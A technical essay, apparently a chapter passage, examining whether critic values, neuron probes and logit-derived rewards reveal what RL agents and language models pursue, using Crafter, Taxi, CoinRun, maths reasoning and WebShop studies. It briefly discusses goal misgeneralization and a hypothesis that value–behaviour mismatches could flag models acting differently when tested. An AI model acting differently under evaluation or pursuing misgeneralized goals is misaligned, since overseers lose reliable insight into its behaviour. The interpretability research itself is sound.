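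The tool's usefulness pushes the value up, but by less. If the agent could lose the pickaxe after collecting the reward for making it, it would need ten steps to make another, for no reward. Its value would then be 0.75, so having the pickaxe would be worth 0.08. But tools in Crafter never wear out or disappear, so an agent without a stone pickaxe has never yet collected the reward for making one. When the agent makes one, the critic's output falls by 0.83. This combines a loss of 0.91 from the reward no longer being ahead with a gain of 0.08 from having the tool, and the output doesn't show the two parts separately.

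The effect is stronger because the agent can't remember earlier steps. It also can't see its achievement counts under Hafner's rules, so its inventory is its best record of which rewards it has already collected. An observer who didn't know this could easily mistake a lower value after the agent gets a tool for a dislike of tools.

As in the corridor, a suitable potential would reverse the result without changing the best behaviour. Suppose the designer had set Φ to −2 whenever the agent holds the stone pickaxe and to 0 otherwise. Making the pickaxe would then give a reward of 1 − 0.99 × 2 = −0.98. The critic's value would be 0.83 + 2 = 2.83 with the pickaxe and 1.66 without it, so the agent would appear to prize the tool.

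Rewards the agent hasn't yet earned can also add almost nothing to the value. In one episode that Naderi and colleagues plot, the value is close to zero by step 300, when the agent has almost everything except the diamond. It collects the diamond at step 610. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 310 steps away adds only about 0.04 to the value, even if the agent is certain to get it.

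### When usefulness wins

The diamond test used states just before the agent collected its first diamond, when it was facing the diamond with an iron pickaxe in its inventory. In 95.61% of cases, the value was highest when both the diamond and the pickaxe were present. The pickaxe's usefulness outweighed the inventory effect because the agent was one step away from a reward it could not get without the pickaxe.

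Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned when a diamond is collectable, which is plausible, but the ordering alone doesn't prove it. A critic that added one fixed amount for a diamond and another for an iron pickaxe would also give the highest value when both were present. A stricter test is whether the diamond adds more to the value when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't.

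Some of the failures may not be mistakes either. Suppose an edit removes the stone pickaxe from an agent facing iron. The critic cannot distinguish this agent from one that has never made a stone pickaxe. If the agent could make one on the twentieth step and collect the iron on the fortieth, the two rewards would be worth 0.83 + 0.68 = 1.51, more than the 1 for collecting the iron at once. An accurate critic would then assign a higher value to the state without the pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues excluded states where the agent was already carrying the materials for a new one, but the agent might find them nearby. Stone pickaxes need only wood and stone, which may be part of the reason the iron ordering held less often than the diamond ordering.

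For common materials, the inventory effect can outweigh the tool's usefulness. Naderi and colleagues report that the critic typically gives a lower value to a scene with stone and a wood pickaxe than to the same scene without the pickaxe, although the agent needs the pickaxe to collect the stone. So a tool can raise the value in one scene and lower it in another, depending on how near the next reward is and how much reward the tool's absence implies.

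None of these orderings shows that the diamond is an end rather than a means. If the diamond gave no reward itself but opened a chest worth 1 on the next step, it would contribute 0.99 to the value instead of 1, and the critic would pass the same test.

### What the premium on water is for

For the water test, Naderi and colleagues took states five steps before the agent drank and set its health to 2 or 9 and its water level to 0 or 9. They defined the premium on water as the value with water in view minus the value without it. In 82.25% of states, the premium was positive and largest when both health and water level were low. Thirst raised the premium more consistently than low health did. Lowering the water level from 9 to 0 raised it in 98.47% of states when health was 2, while lowering health from 9 to 2 raised it in 85.63% when the water level was 0.

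This fits the rules of the game, since an agent without water slowly loses health and eventually dies. But the reward could come from the health points themselves or from achievements the agent can complete only if it survives.

We can estimate the first part from the timings in Hafner's code. An agent that lacks water loses a health point every 16 steps, and one that has everything it needs regains a point every 26 steps. Starting from a health of 2, an agent that never drinks loses 0.16 in discounted reward before it dies, while one that drinks and recovers fully gains 0.28. The difference in health reward is 0.44, the same as the discounted value of a single achievement on the 82nd step from now (0.99⁸¹).

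A premium of 0.44 would therefore fit either a game that rewards only health or one that rewards only achievements. The agent recovers health for its own sake in the first game, but in the second, health has value only because a dead agent can't collect a diamond. The inverse Bellman step can't be applied to these results because it needs action values, and the tests recorded only state values.

The agent also earns an achievement for its first drink in an episode, and this reward is a third possible source of the premium. The tests used the first suitable state in each episode, so the agent may often have been only a few steps from earning it.

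An experimenter could narrow this down by combining the water edit with the inventory edit. If the premium shrank when the agent appeared to have completed nearly everything, later achievements would probably account for part of it. The experimenter would still be relying on the published reward rule to know what the inventory stands for.

### Why the episodes end in lava

The agent ended 69.0% of its evaluation episodes by walking into lava. It did so in 78.0% of the episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64.2% of the others. Just before it entered the lava, the predicted value was negative in 71.84% of cases, and food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2%. Health was still full in 57.2%.

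Naderi and colleagues describe states with negative values as "depressed" and compare the agent with people who have achieved all their goals. The reward rule explains the negative values more simply. An agent with full health and every achievement completed can earn more reward only by losing health and then regaining it. If it loses a point on the tenth step and regains it on the fortieth, its discounted total is −0.1 × 0.99⁹ + 0.1 × 0.99³⁹ = −0.024. Walking into lava ends the episode with a total of 0, which is slightly better.

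This depends on how the software treats lava. In Hafner's original code, lava sets health to 0, so an agent with full health would lose 0.9 by stepping into it. Naderi and colleagues report that lava carries no negative reward in the version they used. Matthews and colleagues list differences from the original in creatures and terrain, but none in lava. However, the documentation of EnvPool, a software library that also runs these games, lists lava separately from death in the classic version, which fits what Naderi and colleagues report. Under the original rule, ending the episode this way would have been a serious mistake for the same agent.

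### A penalty that changed the task

Naderi and colleagues then trained a second agent with a penalty of −2 for dying, including by lava. This agent did not end its episodes this way, and it collected diamonds and ate ripe plants much more often than the first.

The penalty was not potential-based shaping. To get −2 at death from a potential, the designer would have to set Φ to 2 in every state where the agent is alive and to 0 once the episode ends. The agent would then also receive 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02 for each step it survived. These small penalties and the final −2 always have a discounted total of −2, whether the agent dies on the next step or a thousand steps later, so the agent would gain nothing by delaying death.

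The actual penalty left out the deduction for staying alive. Dying now lowers the return by 2, but dying on the hundredth step from now lowers it by only 2 × 0.99⁹⁹ = 0.74, so survival has value in itself. The second agent had a different task, so its critic would have to predict different returns.

The formula is better evidence for this than the change in behaviour, because even a constant shift in the potential changed what the agents did in Müller and Kudenko's experiments.

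### Knowing the critic and knowing the agent

Naderi and colleagues argue that edits like these could help with safety by exposing the features that dominate an agent's predicted return before they lead to harmful behaviour. The study gives this some support, because the inventory effect is not in the reward rule and a researcher looking only at scores would have missed it. The edits also show when the critic learns something, since the ordering corresponding to an achievement began to hold as the agent began to succeed at it during training. The method works well for finding which information affects the critic's prediction, and in which direction.

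The critic's values may not explain the agent's actions, because in PPO the actor picks every action during play from its own output. Deleting the critic from the saved model would not change how often the agent walks into lava. So the negative values before lava don't by themselves show that the agent ended its episodes because of them.

The critic could have had this effect during training. If it predicts −0.02 for a state and the agent steps into lava for a reward of 0, the TD error is 0.02, which makes the step more likely next time. This reasonably explains how the habit formed, but it depends on the critic's predictions at that time, which the saved copy may not preserve.

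The negative values are also slightly odd. An exact critic accounts for the agent's own next move, so if the actor is certain to step into lava, the value should equal the expected return, which is 0. A negative value means that the actor might have done something worse instead, or that the critic was wrong. The 71.84% figure counts only signs, so −0.001 and −0.5 count equally. It would be more informative alongside the share of negative values in similar states where the agent did not step into lava. In the remaining 28.16% of cases, the agent entered the lava even though the predicted value wasn't negative.

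The low levels of food, water and energy support Naderi and colleagues' explanation better, since they suggest that the agent tends to enter lava when its health is about to decline. A direct test would be to edit the actor's input so that food and water appear full. If this made the actor much less likely to step into nearby lava, it would be evidence that the action depends on those levels. The success of the −2 penalty doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because a penalty for dying also teaches an agent to avoid accidents.

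Another experiment gives reason to check the actor separately. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a PPO agent in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent is supposed to reach a coin. The critic gave its highest values to states where the agent was touching a wall it had not yet passed. The actor kept moving right, even past the wall. Anyone who took the critic's highest-valued states as the agent's goal would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

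*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a related difference between actors and critics that did not share an internal representation. The actor's representation came to hold more information about which action led from one state to the next, while the critic's held less about the action and more about how successive states are related. So a rule that researchers find in a critic may be missing from the actor. The same gap appears with value signals in language-model agents.

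### Passengers and keys

In Crafter, having a tool lowers the value because the agent has already received the reward for it. In the Taxi game, a taxi drives around a small grid, picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. Delivery gives a reward of 20, a wrong pick-up or drop-off gives −10, and a correct pick-up earns no bonus. Having a passenger raises the value because the delivery reward is still to come.

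In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) fitted a simple linear formula to the agent's values, with one weight for each of 19 features of the state. Averaged over ten training runs, the largest weight was on having the passenger in the taxi. Kim and colleagues rightly call this a key subgoal, because having the passenger on board is a means to the reward of 20. But the weight alone would look the same if the designer had rewarded the agent for every step with a passenger on board.

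Weights for different kinds of feature may not be comparable either. There are 19 features, which matches the game's total of five rows, five columns, five passenger positions and four destinations. If each feature marks one of these, exactly one row feature and one passenger feature are active in every state. Adding 5 to all the passenger weights and subtracting 5 from all the row weights would then leave every value unchanged, so the fit can't show that the passenger matters more than the taxi's row. It can still show that having the passenger on board is better than having them wait at a particular stop.

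Kim and colleagues also use VRAIL's fitted formula as a potential, train the agent further on the shaped reward, and fit the formula again. Linear VRAIL learned the task in all ten runs, while the same learning algorithm without VRAIL learned it in eight of ten. But if the formula matched the values perfectly and the next fit used values learned from the shaped reward, those values would all be 0. The weight on the passenger would then be 0 too, even though the taxi would still need a passenger to earn anything.

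Changing the environment can show whether an agent pursues a means for its own sake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a maze in which an agent earns reward for opening chests and uses up a key on each one. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that wanted only chests would behave much like one that also wanted keys, since both need nearly every key. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that also wanted keys would usually make long detours to collect spare keys, while the other would head for the chests once it had enough.

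## Value signals found by probing language models

Unlike the Crafter agent, a language model that a company releases usually comes without a critic or a full published reward rule. Its developers may have used a critic during training, but the model doesn't need one to write text. Researchers looking for a value signal in such a model therefore use its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They record these numbers while the model works on many problems and train a probe, a small separate model, to predict some quantity from them. If the probe predicts well on new problems, the hidden states contain information about that quantity.

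In 2026, one team probed for state values and TD errors in models that solve maths problems, and another probed for action values in models that navigate a grid and shop online.

### A probe for the chance of a correct answer

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

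Xu and colleagues give a reason to expect a capable model to represent the value function V, though they present it as motivation for their search rather than proof. With entropy regularisation, the logarithm of an action's probability under the optimal policy is proportional to its advantage, Q − V, so a good policy and a value function are closely related. But the policy depends only on that difference. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that the same policy fits any value function, so a model could pick every token well without representing V.

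Their probe is a two-layer network that takes the hidden state from one layer of the language model and outputs a single number. They train it by TD learning. Until the answer is finished, there is no reward, so the TD error is γV(s') − V(s). At the end, the error is the final reward minus the last prediction. The discount factor is 0.99999, so the reward for a correct answer a thousand tokens away is discounted by only about 1%.

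Xu and colleagues then tested how much of the hidden state the probe needs. They call each number in the hidden state a neuron. For each neuron, they added up the absolute values of the weights connecting it to the probe, then removed the neurons with the smallest totals. The probe did about as well with less than 1% of the neurons as with all of them, and they call the remaining ones value neurons.

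They measure "about as well" by the AUC, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a randomly drawn question the model will answer correctly than to one it will get wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. For predictions made before the model had written anything, the value neurons averaged 0.67 across four small open models and two benchmarks, one of competition maths and one of science questions. A linear probe on the full hidden state averaged 0.60, and the model's stated confidence averaged 0.52.

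Question length alone gave an average AUC of 0.62, and for the smallest of the four models it outperformed the value neurons on both benchmarks. Before the model answers, then, the probe may be detecting little more than how hard the question is. After the model had finished its answer, the probe's AUC mostly stayed above 0.8 on another set of maths problems, so the signal improves once the model has produced some working.

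### Removing the value neurons

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses the value neurons, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and measured the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. The intact model solved 75.2% of the MATH500 problems.

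| Neurons set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Neurons from a next-token probe | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 74.6% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 71.6% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

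The next-token probe has the same design as the value probe but predicts the next token instead of the answer's correctness. Wanda is an existing method for finding parts of a network that can be removed without much harm.

The value neurons clearly affect the model's performance, but it is harder to show that they do so because they represent value, since one neuron can take part in many computations. Xu and colleagues address this by comparing reasoning with factual recall. When they set the value neurons in layer 2 to zero, accuracy fell by 38.2 points on MATH500, 40.2 on grade-school maths problems and 16.0 on the science questions. On two sets of short factual questions, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 on the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specifically linked to reward.

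Answer length could also explain much of this pattern. If the damage made the model fail at 4% of its steps on any task, it would still get 96% of one-step answers right, but only 0.96²⁰ ≈ 44% of answers that need twenty correct steps. The factual questions need few steps, so general damage would barely affect them. A long task that needs no reasoning, such as copying out a page of figures, would help separate the two explanations.

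The recall test also covered only layer 2. Its result might have been quite different in layer 5, where accuracy on MATH500 fell to 1.2% and the model may have stopped producing usable text.

Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence", although their abstract claims causal evidence. They name two possible confounds. A probe trained on a different sample of the model's answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with ones whose activations are unusually large, so removing them could be disruptive whatever they represent. To test the second possibility in layer 2, they removed four kinds of unusual activation or weight that earlier research had identified. The most damaging removal lowered the score on the grade-school problems by 11.4 points, compared with 40.2 for the value neurons. This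 is evidence against the second confound, but they still leave it open. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the results.

Their tests used models with up to 32 billion parameters and only tasks with a checkable outcome. An essay has no agreed final score, so this method would have nothing to train the probe on.

### Dopamine neurons

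The second kind of neuron in the study takes its name from experiments on monkeys. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that dopamine cells in an untrained monkey did not respond to a light but fired more after the monkey received juice. Once the monkey had learned that juice followed the light, the cells fired in response to the light instead. If the juice didn't come, their activity dipped.

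A TD error follows the same pattern. In this example, the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. Before training, the light has a value of 0, so the error at the juice is 1. After training, the light has a value of 1. It comes on without warning, so the error at the light is 1, and the error at the juice is 1 − 1 = 0. If no juice comes after the light, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

Xu and colleagues looked for language-model neurons with a similar pattern. They split each answer into paragraphs, let the model finish the answer several times from the end of each one, and took the share of correct endings as the value of the text so far. If three in ten endings are correct before a paragraph and eight in ten after it, the TD error for that paragraph is about 0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors from the hidden states and reduced it to a few neurons as before.

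Xu and colleagues judged this probe by rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the paragraphs in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. The result therefore can't be compared directly with the value probe's accuracy. For paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3 in either direction, the correlation averaged 0.281 across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, which is fairly weak. The average fell to 0.152 when they included every paragraph with a change above 0.1.

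Single neurons can look more convincing. In answers plotted by Xu and colleagues, the activation of one neuron in layer 5 peaks where the model finds a key step and dips where it makes a mistake. Zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers moved the peaks and dips, while zeroing the same number of random neurons changed little. These examples were chosen for display, so the correlation is a better guide to how well the signal works in general.

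Even a weak signal can be useful for choosing between candidates. Xu and colleagues had the model write four versions of each next paragraph, kept the one with the highest predicted TD error, and repeated this until the answer was complete. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random among the four versions. The next best method, which uses the model's own estimate of whether a candidate is correct, averaged 67.3%, and a reward computed from the model's output scores averaged 63.5%. The gain over random choice was 2.3 points on one model and about 8 on each of the other two. A probe trained on MATH500 also helped with the grade-school problems, raising accuracy to 94.4% from 90.7% for random choice.

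In this search, all four versions continue the same text, so they share the same value before the paragraph. The version with the highest TD error is therefore the one after which success is most likely.

### Why an accurate error signal hides shaping

If a model had an accurate internal signal for reward errors, that signal would not reveal the potential, which drops out of the shaped TD error completely, as the earlier formula shows. A state value has the opposite problem as evidence about goals, since its level depends on the potential.

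Imagine that a lab trained a maths model with a shaping term whose potential is 0.3 once the answer contains an equation and 0 before that and after the end. The model now writes a paragraph with its first equation, which raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.4 to 0.9. Without discounting, the TD error for the paragraph is:

- without shaping: 0 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5
- with shaping: 0.3 + (0.9 − 0.3) − 0.4 = 0.5

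When the answer ends, the 0.3 is deducted from the reward. The value of the unfinished text already included this deduction, so it adds nothing to the error signal either. The error signals in this model are therefore the same as in a model trained without the equation bonus.

A bonus that the designer never takes back does change the error. Suppose the model gets an extra 0.3 for its first equation, and half of its possible continuations would have contained one. The value before the paragraph is then 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, and the error is 0.3 + 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.65. The error signal can therefore reveal an added reward that changes the task, but not one guaranteed to leave the task unchanged.

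The shaping terms cancel only after the values have adjusted to the shaping. Earlier in training the errors could differ, but Wiewiora's equivalence result implies that other starting values could produce the same errors without shaping.

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, there is no reward at all until the answer is complete. The error for each paragraph before the end is therefore

δ = γV(s') − V(s)

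This is the formula for potential-based shaping, with V as the potential. The dopamine probe predicts a difference between two values, which contains no separate information about reward. If the chance of success goes from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.9 over two paragraphs and the third completes a correct answer, the errors are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. They add up to 0.6, the final reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.4. The outcome enters this sum only because Xu and colleagues set the value of a finished answer equal to its reward.

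The peak at a key step means that a correct final answer became more likely, so the step had instrumental value. The peak is easy to mistake for a reward for good reasoning, and a developer could use it as one, but the model received no reward for the step in these experiments. If a model had instead been rewarded for each good step, an unexpected good step could produce a peak of the same height.

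### Agents that choose worse than a probe predicts

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model's next choice agrees with the value signal, which the maths study didn't check. It tested language-model agents, which act over several steps and see the results of their actions. The models were Qwen2.5, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

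In one environment, the agent has 24 moves to reach a goal on a 5 by 5 grid. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists everything it has discovered so far, along with its position and the goal. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal in only 12.6% of cases, and the other two models in 55% and 58%. All three often moved back and forth between the same cells.

For the grid, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict four numbers, one for each possible move. Each number is minus the length of the shortest path to the goal from the cell the move leads to, treating undiscovered cells as free. This target is a potential that the experimenters chose, like the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 in Klassen's row of states, and doesn't come from the agent's training or scores. It also equals the optimal value if every move has a reward of −1 and the undiscovered cells really are free,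 so it is a sensible choice for an agent prompted to use the fewest steps.

The other environment is WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent reads a request for a product, searches, clicks on items and buys one, and the shop scores the purchase between 0 and 1. WebShop has no map from which to compute the right choice, so Luo and colleagues estimated action values by sampling. For each product the agent might click, they let the agent continue from there 40 times and averaged the scores. They then tested whether the probe could identify which of two products on the same page had the higher average.

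The standard error of an average of 40 scores between 0 and 1 can be as large as 0.08, and that of a difference between two such averages can be as large as 0.11. Luo and colleagues kept every pair whose averages differed, so some labels may be wrong for products of nearly equal value.

They compared the probe's choice with the agent's own:

| | Both right | Probe right, agent wrong | Agent right, probe wrong | Both wrong |
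|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

The probe was right while the agent was wrong in 34.2–58.3% of grid states and 39.8–43.9% of WebShop states. Luo and colleagues use the term value–policy dissociation for cases where the agent takes one action even though its hidden states contain the information that another is better.

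When a known wall forced a detour on the grid, the probe still ranked the moves well, while a rule that counted rows and columns ranked them wrongly. The probe was therefore using more than straight-line distance. A linear probe can't search for a path by itself, so the model must have worked out something about routes around walls.

In WebShop, the gap between probe and agent is in one respect wider than the table shows. The two Qwen models picked the better product about half the time whether the probe was right or wrong, so knowing that the probe was right would barely help an observer predict what these agents would do. This may be partly because Luo and colleagues kept only pages where the agent chose at least two different products in 48 samples.

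"Wrong" here means wrong by the experimenters' target. They computed the grid target as if undiscovered cells were free, but their prompt included a warning that unknown does not mean free. An agent that preferred cells it knew to be safe would sometimes take a longer route on purpose, which would appear in the table as an error. The frequent looping suggests that most of the errors were real failures, but the table alone doesn't show whether an agent failed to use a value or pursued a slightly different goal.

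Luo and colleagues also tried to change the agents' choices by shifting the hidden state along the direction that the probe uses to read value, but the effects were limited and inconsistent. Edits learned from differences in hidden states between better and worse options worked better, especially in later layers, and improved results in both environments. In the grid, they learned the edits from pairs of prompts that differed in whether a certain cell was a wall. As they note, other information may change along with the value in such a pair, so the edit may work partly by adding the information that a wall is there.

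In Crafter, the actor and the critic had separate outputs, and in CoinRun those outputs could imply different stopping points for the agent. A language-model agent has no separate actor and critic, but the results suggest a similar separation within its single network. A quantity that predicts how well things will go does not necessarily determine what the agent does next.

### Comparing actions and comparing states

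Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from every action value in a state, so it can't change the difference between the action values of two products on the same shop page.

Two different pages can have different potentials. Suppose one page has a state value of 0.8 and a potential of 0.6, while another has a state value of 0.5 and a potential of 0. Subtracting the potentials gives shaped values of 0.2 and 0.5, so the better page looks worse. An observer could use such a signal to tell which product an agent should prefer on a given page, but not which page the agent would rather be on.

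The WebShop probe compares products on one page, so this protection applies to it. It does not apply to the grid probe, whose target has one number for each move, because each number describes only the cell the move leads to and leaves out the reward for the step. Suppose the left cell is 2 steps from the goal and the right cell is 4 steps away, so the targets are −2 and −4. With a potential of 3 on the left cell alone, the shaped state values would be −5 and −4, and the right cell would appear better. Shaped action values would still favor the left cell, because they include the reward of 3 for stepping into it.

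This didn't distort Luo and colleagues' results, because they calculated the target themselves and added no potential to it. The same problem could mislead someone who found a signal for the next state's value in a model with an unknown training history and used it to compare moves.

Even a comparison that shaping cannot change doesn't distinguish ends from means. In WebShop, we know that a click is only a means to the final score because the shop's rules are public.

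### The experimenter supplies the reward

Both probes learned to predict labels that the experimenters had chosen to represent value. Xu and colleagues labelled correct answers 1, while Luo and colleagues used distance to the goal and the shop's score. These are natural choices, and the label probably matches the training reward closely for the Qwen models trained on maths problems. But training a probe to predict the chosen labels can't confirm that they were the right ones.

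Applying the inverse Bellman step to an accurate value probe gives 0 for every unfinished answer, 1 for a finished answer that is correct, and 0 for a finished answer that is wrong. This is the reward Xu and colleagues used to train the probe. If the model's developers had also rewarded polite phrasing, for example, the calculated reward would not include it.

We can also reverse the label, giving a reward of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. If we ignore the tiny discount, the value of each unfinished answer becomes 1 − V. The probe can predict this by flipping the signs of its final weights and adjusting a constant. The weights that connect it to the hidden state can stay the same, so the same neurons would rank highest, and setting them to zero would do the same damage. The experiment would then identify them as value neurons for failure, even though the model's behavior hasn't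 changed.

These findings are still informative, because a probe can predict a label only if the hidden states contain information about it, and the chance of a correct answer is not trivial to compute. But a model can forecast an outcome well without preferring it, just as a doctor may know which patients will recover from a cold within a week without having done anything to bring that about.

Much of this signal also seems to predate the training that rewarded correct answers, which is another reason for caution. Xu and colleagues ran the same analysis on the base version of Qwen2.5, before the reinforcement learning on maths problems, and on two models that different teams had trained from it. About 44% of the base model's top 1% of neurons were also in the top 1% for each trained model, against about 1% expected by chance. A model that learns to predict text may well need to track whether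 an argument is going right, since people write differently after a mistake. The overlap could also partly reflect neurons with large activations, which related models may have in common.

The next-token probe was meant as a control for the label, but predicting one token is very different from predicting how an answer will end. A closer control would keep the TD learning and change only the outcome, for example to whether the final answer is even or the text runs past 500 words. If removing the neurons for these outcomes did as much harm, the case for a reward system would be considerably weaker. The equivalent for the grid would be a probe for the distance to a cell that nobody has named as the goal. If that distance were just as easy to decode, the original probe would have decoded a map of the grid rather than an evaluation of the moves.

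Xu and colleagues can claim that a few neurons in several open models are enough to predict success better than chance, and that removing these neurons seriously impairs one model's maths. Luo and colleagues can claim that hidden states often contain enough information to pick the better action when the agent picks the worse one. The claim that a model wants to succeed goes further, because it is about why the model acts as it does.

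An experiment could test part of it by separating success from correctness. Researchers could tell the model that wrong answers earn the points on a set of problems. If the model then answered wrongly on purpose and the value neurons became more active as a wrong answer took shape, the signal would seem to follow whatever the model was aiming for. If the model aimed for errors but the neurons still followed correctness, their activity would be better described as a forecast of whether the answer is right. Xu and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that a mismatch between internal value estimates and behaviour might help identify models that act differently when they detect a test, but they say it still needs direct evaluation.

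## Rewards computed from a language model's output scores

Researchers had to supply labels to train their probes. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to get a reward out of a language model without labels. They start from the logits, the raw scores that a model computes for every possible next token and that the softmax function then turns into probabilities. They call the result the endogenous reward and argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains it.

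For a complete response, this reward is the logarithm of the response's probability plus a constant. The reward for a single token also contains a potential, which cannot be determined from the text the model writes.

### From logits to rewards

As in the maths study by Xu and colleagues, the state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The state and action determine the next state.

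Write Q(s,a) for the logit of token a in state s. The softmax gives the token the probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/α)

where the sum runs over all tokens b and α is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. An agent that gets a bonus for keeping its choices random follows the same formula, with its optimal action values in place of the logits. Li and colleagues therefore read the logits as "soft" action values. The matching soft state value is the log-sum-exp of the logits:

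V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/α)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits 2 and 1, and α is 1. Their probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, and the soft value is ln(e² + e¹) = 2.31. This is the average logit under those probabilities, 1.73, plus a bonus of 0.58 for the randomness of the choice.

The inverse soft Bellman operator then computes a reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γV(s')

It is the inverse Bellman step from the corridor with soft values. The definition of the softmax implies that Q(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s), and with α and γ both equal to 1 this gives

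r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s')

When the rewards are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, as potentials do in a shaped return. If the value after the end of the response is zero, the sum is the log-probability of the response plus V(prompt), and V(prompt) is the same for every response to that prompt.

Li and colleagues justify reading logits as action values by comparing two training objectives. Next-token training maximises log π(a|s) for the tokens in the data. An existing form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for action values that explain an expert's recorded choices, maximises Q(s,a) − V(s). The two objectives are equal up to the factor α, so the logits also solve the second problem. They are not the only solution, because adding a constant to every action value in a state changes Q(s,a) and V(s) by the same amount and leaves the objective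 unchanged.

### Two models with the same output

The logits 5 and 4 also give probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, but their soft value is 5.31. In general, adding c(s) to all the logits in state s leaves every probability unchanged and shifts the extracted reward by c(s) − γc(s'), which is potential-based shaping with Φ = −c.

Suppose two small models, A and B, answer a question with "Yes" or "No", followed by a full stop or an exclamation mark. Model B is a copy of model A with 3 added to both logits in the state after "Yes".

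| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits at the start (Yes, No) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Logits after "Yes" (full stop, exclamation mark) | 2, 1 | 5, 4 |
| Logits after "No" (full stop, exclamation mark) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Reward for "Yes" | −0.31 | −3.31 |
| Reward for "No" | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Reward for a full stop after "Yes" | 2 | 5 |
| Reward for a full stop after "No" | 2 | 2 |
| Total for "Yes" and a full stop | 1.69 | 1.69 |
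| Total for "No" and a full stop | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Both models output "Yes" nearly three times as often as "No". The extracted reward for "Yes" is higher than for "No" in model A but lower in model B. Someone who read model B's token rewards as preferences would conclude that it prefers "No", even though it usually outputs "Yes".

Such a change is easy to make in a real model. The last layer computes each token's logit by multiplying the hidden state by that token's list of weights. If we add the same list of numbers to every token's weights, all the logits in a state shift by the same amount, which depends on the hidden state. The edited model gives every token the same probability as before, but its token rewards are different.

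Li and colleagues acknowledge that the endogenous reward is a shaped version of the log-probability, with the soft value as the potential (−V in the sign convention used here). They add that the two rewards have the same optimal policy and value function, but only the policy is the same. For an agent with the randomness bonus, the soft value is 0 in every state if the reward is the log-probability alone, and V(s) if it is the endogenous reward.

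### What the theory and the tests cover

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists two assumptions behind the endogenous reward: that the training text consists of nearly optimal demonstrations, and that each token leads to a definite next state. The second assumption is true by construction, but the first is doubtful for web text, whose writers had many purposes and often made mistakes.

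Li and colleagues say that nobody could recover the true reward even with a perfect expert, since many rewards lead to the same policy. They instead prove that, for two responses to the same prompt, the preference probabilities computed from the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most αHε/2. H is the length of the response in tokens, and ε is the largest error in the model's log-probability for any token in any state. For a response of 1,000 tokens with α = 1, an ε of 0.01 gives a limit of 5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. To guarantee a difference below 0.1, ε would have to be under 0.0002.

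Another theorem gives an upper limit on how far a model falls short of the expert after reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward. This limit grows in proportion to H, while the limit for the original model grows with H². Because these are upper limits, they don't establish that a particular model will improve. Li and colleagues also show that a second round of this training would return the same policy.

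Taken literally, maximising this reward without any penalty means always giving the response with the highest probability under the original model.

They then tested the reward in three ways and describe the results as initial:

- On RM-Bench, a set of paired responses with known preferences, they added up the token rewards and picked the response with the higher total. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this gave an average accuracy of 70.2%. The best reward model trained on preference data reached 70.1%, and the best other method without training reached 64.6%.
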